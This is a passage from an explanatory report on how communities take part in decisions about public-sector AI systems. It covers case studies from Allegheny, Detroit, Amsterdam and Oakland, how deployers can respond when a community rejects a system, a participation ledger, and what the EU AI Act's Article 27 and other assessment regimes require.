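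The commission can only advise, which would put it no higher than the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder. It has more influence than that rank suggests because the council must hear from it before acting. A deployer that will not give up the final decision can still commit to hearing from a similar body first.

### How well the argument holds up

The three cases fit the theory, but Pandey and Saxena chose them to illustrate different forms of the trap. They interviewed no officials, so they cannot tell whether an objection disappeared because a form had no place for it or because officials heard it and rejected it. New categories would help only with the first problem.

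There is some evidence for the second in Allegheny. The main evidence for the poverty objection is a 2019 study of affected families' views. Rhema Vaithianathan co-wrote it and was also the lead author of the county's report on developing the tool, so at least one person close to the project knew about such objections, even if the official documents left them out. There is similar evidence from Amsterdam, where the city's own project page records the Participation Council's demand to stop, and the pilot still went ahead.

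The Detroit evidence is weaker than it looks. The "record" of the 2020 council meeting is a local radio station's news report, which quotes Petty's objection. Showing that the official record left it out would require checking the council's minutes or a recording. Calling Detroit a case of participation without consequences is also too strong. In 2019, after public protest, the city's police commissioners limited facial recognition to still images in investigations of serious crimes. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had arrested after a false match, and agreed not to arrest people based on facial recognition alone.

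The analysis of Oakland covers the law's wording more than its results. A better test is how many purchases the city council has refused or changed. In 2019 the council banned city departments from using facial recognition, but so did San Francisco, which had no commission like Oakland's.

Pandey and Saxena say that one counterexample would refute their argument: a well-designed participatory process that gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. The Scandinavian projects suggest that the remedy Pandey and Saxena propose has limits. Although the printers had strong unions and a favourable law, Aftonbladet's managers still rejected the new organisation of work. Outside power seems necessary in most cases, but people also need time, money and information to use it.

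The theory is most useful as a warning about how forms are laid out. If a consultation report has headings for "usability", "privacy" and "accuracy" but none for "reasons not to proceed", its writer will have nowhere to put the most important objection.

### When a group rejects the system

A deployer that takes a rejection seriously has five main options. Each suits a different kind of objection, so the deployer should first find out what people object to.

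| Response | When it is justified | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | People object to a feature that developers can remove without defeating the purpose | Objections to the purpose |
| Narrow the use | The harm comes from certain uses or falls on certain groups | The fear that the use will widen again |
| Add an appeal | People will learn of an error, and someone independent can reverse it in time | Harm that happens before the appeal |
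| Pilot with a stopping rule | The two sides disagree about facts, and the pilot can do little lasting harm | Objections of principle |
| Do not deploy | The harm is grave or irreversible, lies in the purpose itself, or outweighs the benefit after every safeguard | The faults of the existing process |

The Allegheny objection could lead to several of these. If families object to particular data, such as welfare payment records, developers can remove them and measure how much accuracy falls. If families fear that a high score will bias the investigator, the county can hide the score once hotline staff have made their decision. An appeal would help them less, because an investigation can frighten a child and parents long before anyone reviews it. If families object to the state scoring them at all, no change to the model will satisfy them, and somebody has to decide whether to proceed against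 their wishes.

A pilot is only a fair test if the deployer decides in advance what result would end it. The rule should name the measure, the threshold, the date, the person who must act, and what happens if the result is unclear. Suppose half of a city's fraud investigations find nothing wrong, and the city expects a new tool to reduce this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of investigations needed in each group is roughly

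n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of needless investigations with the old method and the new. This gives about 385 investigations chosen by the tool and another 385 chosen the old way. If the city expected a reduction to only 45%, it would need about 1,560 of each. A city that cannot run so many should not promise that a pilot will settle the dispute.

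If a pilot's results are unclear, the deployer should normally stop using the tool. The deployer asked for permission to try it, and the people in the pilot bore the risk, so the deployer should have to show that it works. Oakland's ordinance similarly requires the council to find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Without this default, a pilot can become permanent because nobody proved that the tool failed.

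Not deploying is easiest to justify when a simpler measure would achieve the same aim, or when the people refusing have a right to decide, as an iwi may have over its recordings. In other cases the deployer has to compare the tool with the existing process, which may also be biased. Bias in the existing process is a reason to improve it, but does not by itself justify a tool that does a different kind of harm.

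A group's rejection should weigh more if its members bear most of the harm and cannot avoid the system. A shopper who dislikes a recommendation engine can go elsewhere, but a family reported to a hotline has no alternative. Whether the objectors speak for many others in their position also matters. In Detroit, the councillor who answered Petty said what crime victims wanted. A survey of residents, with separate results for crime victims and for people the police stop most often, could have tested his claim and shown how many people shared Petty's objection.

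### The case against wide participation

Some critics think AI projects need less public participation, or at least a different kind. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that involving more people in more decisions about AI is expensive, often duplicates what democratic institutions already do, and can create new injustices. Not everyone has time to participate, and participants may overlook moral problems that an expert or an official would notice. He would rather make the public administration that governs AI more democratic.

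The objection that consultation takes too much time and effort is well supported. Arnstein found Model Cities residents who attended three to five meetings a week without knowing their basic rights under the programme. Oakland's commission depended on volunteers, and lack of time and knowledge held back the Scandinavian unions. One answer is to pay people. Philadelphia's residents' organisation received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers and a fee of $7 a meeting for its leaders. Another is to consult widely only where the stakes justify it, so a tool that sorts a council's incoming mail wouldn't need a citizens' assembly.

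Welfare claimants can contribute to these decisions without being able to choose a loss function, which few of them can do. Denver's residents knew what the local stores did for them, which the professional planners did not, and caseworkers in Allegheny noticed things about families that the score did not reflect. Participants can say how an error would harm them, and experts can work out how to avoid it. This division of labour fails when the technical choice is also a moral one, such as which groups should have equal error rates. The experts then have to explain the alternatives in terms that other people can judge.

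The hardest objection to giving participants authority over a decision is that voters cannot remove them, as they can a city council. If twelve people who came to a workshop could veto a policy that most residents support, the result might be less democratic. Arnstein took a similar worry seriously, and listed the arguments that community control would divide public services, cost more, and let a few opportunists speak for the poor.

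She also quoted a reply about Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York. It had 450,000 residents, more than Vermont, but needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress, in 1968. Elected bodies can overlook a group for decades. They can also decide only on matters brought before them, and in Detroit the police had signed their contract before the council had any say.

Both sides could accept something like the Oakland model for public agencies. The elected council makes the final decision, but it has to hear from an independent body first and give its reasons. This is close to Himmelreich's aim of making administration more democratic. The model works less well for private companies, because no elected body approves a firm's hiring software. Unionized employees can bargain through their union, but applicants and customers have to rely on the law.

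### A ledger of contributions

Even where people have some power, they often can't find out what happened to their advice. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a machine-readable record that outsiders can audit. The ledger links each contribution to any resulting change, and each change to a repeatable test.

Suppose residents use an image generator to discuss plans for a public square, and one of them points out that the pictures never show an unbroken path for wheelchairs. The ledger would follow the complaint through these steps:

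1. It records the comment, the person's role, what they have agreed to, and how they are paid. It can use a pseudonym.
2. The developers change the system and link the change to the comment.
3. They write a test, such as a set of prompts and a rule for rating whether the images include a continuous path.
4. They run the test before and after the change, and again on every later version.
5. If a new version fails, an authorised community representative can ask for a pause on that function until the developers have repaired it.
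6. If the test catches a fault, the resident can receive credit, which the organisation may convert into payment.

The fourth step is the most valuable. A promise made at a workshop is easy to forget when a supplier replaces the model a year later, but an automatic test would fail if the path disappeared again.

To see what current projects record, Mushkani examined public documents from four urban planning projects that had involved residents. Three explained how they had recruited people, and one explained what it had paid. None fully described the terms of consent or linked particular contributions to particular changes. Some may have kept better records that they didn't publish.

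Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani has checked only that its format can represent the necessary information. The right to pause a function also depends on the adopting organisation's release procedures or supplier contracts. The records could expose people who criticise an agency, and payment for useful tests could attract contributions made only to earn credit. Mushkani also warns that organisations may concentrate on filling in the fields without sharing any power.

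Pandey and Saxena's argument shows another gap in the ledger. It traces contributions that lead to changes, so it misses a demand not to build the system if the agency ignores that demand. Such an agency could still look very responsive if its ledger were full of small requests it had granted. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish demands for non-deployment and dissenting testimony. The ledger could include these by marking each contribution "accepted", "refused" or "unanswered" and recording who decided and why. An auditor could then count the refusals, and the people who had objected could take the stated reason to a council, a court or a newspaper.

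## What laws and standards require, and how to judge an analysis

The law requires some deployers to do part of a sociotechnical analysis. Most of the relevant laws and standards call for a description of the people a system may affect, but far fewer require anyone to talk to those people.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as education or health care, and any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city that ranks job applicants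 with AI would therefore have to do the assessment, while a private clothing chain using the same software would not.

The assessment must contain six things:

- the deployer's processes in which the system will be used;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect "in the specific context";
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee it;
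- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The third item is in effect a stakeholder list, and given its wording, a deployer should not be able to copy a supplier's general description of users. But in "similar cases" the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the company that made the system. Doing so risks the portability trap, since two cities could run identical software while the caseworkers in one have half as much time for each applicant.

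The deployer sends the completed form to the national regulator and updates the form if it considers the information out of date. The public sees much less. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database before they start. The registration includes a summary of the assessment's findings, according to the Act's annexes as published by the European Commission. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot read. Banks and insurers do not have to register, so the public may never see their assessments.

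None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed it to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities.

Systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other systems that were on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every later copy of the same model. A bank could apparently install a credit-scoring tool in 2029 without assessing it, provided the supplier first sold that model in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. Because the exemption depends on design, it would still apply if the bank's customers,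 staff and lending rules had changed completely since 2026, even though much of the risk depends on the context of use.

The official form is also unfinished. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire, and the final version will be compulsory. The Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 and looking for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

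### Identifying people and consulting them

Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. The only encouragement to do so is in Recital 96, part of the Act's preamble, which explains the law but creates no obligations. It says deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The Act does require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but informing people is only the third rung of Arnstein's ladder.

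EU data protection law is somewhat stronger. An organisation that plans risky processing of personal data must assess it first and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers copy relevant parts of that assessment into the one on fundamental rights, which could carry over some of those views if the deployers consulted people properly. But in a legal opinion on the draft Act, AWO (2023) expected data protection assessments to concentrate in practice on security and confidentiality. Such an assessment could show that a welfare agency stores its files safely but leave out whether the agency wrongly refuses people.

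The instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who must use it | When | Consulting affected people | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use, from December 2027 | Encouraged | Summary, for public authorities |
| EU data protection assessment | Organisations planning high-risk processing of personal data | Before processing | Required "where appropriate" | Not required |
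| US federal memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies with "high-impact" AI | Before use, then continuing | Feedback from end users and the public is a listed practice, but agencies choose the method | Waivers, but not the assessments |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions about people | Before launch, and after major changes | The form records whether it happened | Required |
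| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Map function | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Before deciding to build or deploy, then repeated | Recommended | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, as it is guidance | Throughout the system's life | Recommended | The organisation decides |
| Council of Europe's HUDERIA | Nobody, as it is guidance | Throughout the system's life | Recommended, as a separate stage | Not required |

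The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework's Map function, organisations document a system's intended purpose, setting, users and their expectations, and possible effects on individuals and communities. This should tell them enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision, so the framework expressly allows for not building the system. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

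ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, describes how to assess the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and society. It gives advice and sets no requirements. However, a company that wants a certificate under the related standard ISO/IEC 42001 must carry out some kind of impact assessment.

HUDERIA is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. Users first analyse the context to find out whether the system needs closer study. They then identify and engage stakeholders, assess how severe and likely each harm is, and plan how to reduce it. Of the seven instruments, HUDERIA comes closest to a full sociotechnical analysis.

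### Scores and thresholds in Canada and the United States

Canada's assessment is a questionnaire whose answers about risk determine a raw score. If the answers about safeguards, including consultation, earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score places the system on one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 55%, which puts it at the third level. With enough safeguards, the score falls to 0.85 × 55 = 46.75%, and the system drops to the second level. A human must make the final decision at the third level but not at the second, so a department has a reason to consult people, but also a reason to describe a brief meeting as consultation. The department must publish its answers, so outsiders can at least challenge them.

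American federal agencies follow a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety (quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). For these uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and complete an impact assessment that focuses on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties (ML Strategies, 2025). They had 365 days to document compliance, and must publicly disclose any waivers (JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). The 2024 memo it replaced required agencies to consult "affected communities". The current wording, "end users and the public", may draw attention away from people who are affected by a system but don't use it.

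### What is known about completed assessments

There is little evidence on the quality of these assessments, and there can be none for Article 27 until the duty to carry them out begins. The best indication of how ready deployers are comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in education, employment, migration, policing and social benefits. FRA (2025) found that many of them did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. It also warned that organisations could use unclear parts of the Act's definition of high-risk AI as loopholes. The interviews cannot show how good a finished assessment would be.

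The Dutch city that uses Avola, a welfare tool, assessed the tool's effects on fundamental rights before EU law required it, but dismissed the tool's errors as too marginal to count. A regulator who checked only whether the assessment was complete would have approved it.

In the United States, the deadline for existing high-impact systems was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies about their progress. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency, said they had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassifying a system may be correct, for example if an agency finds that staff hardly use its output. But it is also the easiest way to avoid an assessment, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened unless the agency publishes its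 reasons. The survey did not assess how well agencies did the work.

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary online. For "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report may not have broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to count, so a missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, judges its tool exempt, or is ignoring the rule. The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true.

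### Does a legal duty help?

Supporters of mandatory assessment argue that it makes organisations look for problems they would otherwise miss. Sirpa Rautio, the director of FRA, calls assessing these risks "good practice and good for business" because it builds trust and gives companies legal certainty. Amsterdam's bias tests of Smart Check and its own caseworkers support the point about missed problems. But Amsterdam wanted to find such problems, and a law matters mostly for organisations that don't, which can meet the same duty with far less effort.

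Critics expect the AI Act to produce paperwork, but for different reasons. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU warns that the Act demands too little and could create a "tick box culture". CECU wants deployers to deliberate with affected groups and experts, and it wants more public access to the results. The European network of national human rights institutions also considers stakeholder engagement essential to the assessments (ENNHRI, 2025). By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only delayed the problem.

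Both criticisms can be right about different parts of the same law. A small charity may spend weeks documenting a harmless tool, while a large agency fills in its form in an afternoon and consults nobody. A longer form would help with neither problem, and might worsen the legibility trap by giving officials more boxes for recording complaints they can easily grant.

In a 2021 article, "An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments", Andrew Selbst wrote that these laws aim to make organisations consider harm early enough to prevent it, and to create records from which regulators and the public can learn. He expected companies to bend the first aim towards their own interests, but thought the second could justify the laws anyway. Canada's form is cruder than the EU's, but anyone can read the answers, whereas the EU keeps most of each assessment from the public. If Selbst is right,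 publication matters more than the number of questions, and the EU gives up much of the benefit by withholding its assessments.

Two publications can help deployers who want to do more than the minimum. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase assessment for public authorities. *Proposing PaFRIA* describes a version of the Article 27 process in which affected people take part.

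### Six tests for a finished analysis

A councillor, journalist or union representative who receives a finished analysis rarely has time to redo it. Six questions will expose most weak ones.

1. **Are the affected people named specifically enough to be found?** "Citizens" or "end users" will not do. "Single parents who apply for housing benefit" tells the reader whom to telephone.
2. **Did anyone observe the work?** Look for dates, places and something that surprised the observer. A flow chart usually shows only how managers imagine the work.
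3. **Are people's wants reported by group?** An overall approval rate can hide a group that objects.
4. **Does each concern lead to a measure or a stated reason for none?** Pick the most hostile comment and try to trace what happened to it.
5. **Could the answer have been no?** Check whether the analysis was finished before the organisation signed the contract, and whether it names a result that would have stopped the project.
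6. **Who must act if conditions change?** The analysis should name a post, a trigger and a deadline. "We will monitor the system" names none of them.

The six questions are about the process, so an analysis can pass them all and still lead to a bad decision. A fail is more informative because it identifies something the reader can ask the organisation to supply.

Amsterdam's published record of Smart Check is a demanding trial for the tests because few organisations have released so much. The table also shows whether Article 27 would require a deployer to meet each test.

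| Test | Would Article 27 require it? | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| People named | Yes, by category | Mostly. The city compared nationalities and genders, but corrected the model only for nationality |
| Work observed | No. A description of the process is enough | No. The city measured caseworkers' bias, but no published account describes how they decided whom to suspect |
| Wants by group | No | Partly. The Participation Council's advice is on record, but the views of ordinary caseworkers are not |
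| Concerns answered | Partly. The deployer must plan for risks it has identified, but need not answer objections | Partly. The developers removed age from the model, while the city set aside the advice to stop |
| "No" was possible | No. The deployer reports its findings and needs no approval | Yes. The alderman ended the project after the pilot |
| Someone must act | Partly. The deployer describes its governance and decides when to update | Partly. The alderman acted, but in 2025 the public register still described the pilot as under way |

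The failure on the second test had practical consequences. Someone who spent a few weeks beside the caseworkers, counting what they passed on and asking why, could have noticed before the pilot how atypical the training data were. The developers might then have set a higher threshold.

A deployer could comply with Article 27 without observing any work, reporting what any group wants or considering whether to drop the tool. On the fifth test, Amsterdam did much more than Article 27 requires. But it dropped the tool only after piloting it on real applicants, about 20 months after the Participation Council had advised it to stop.
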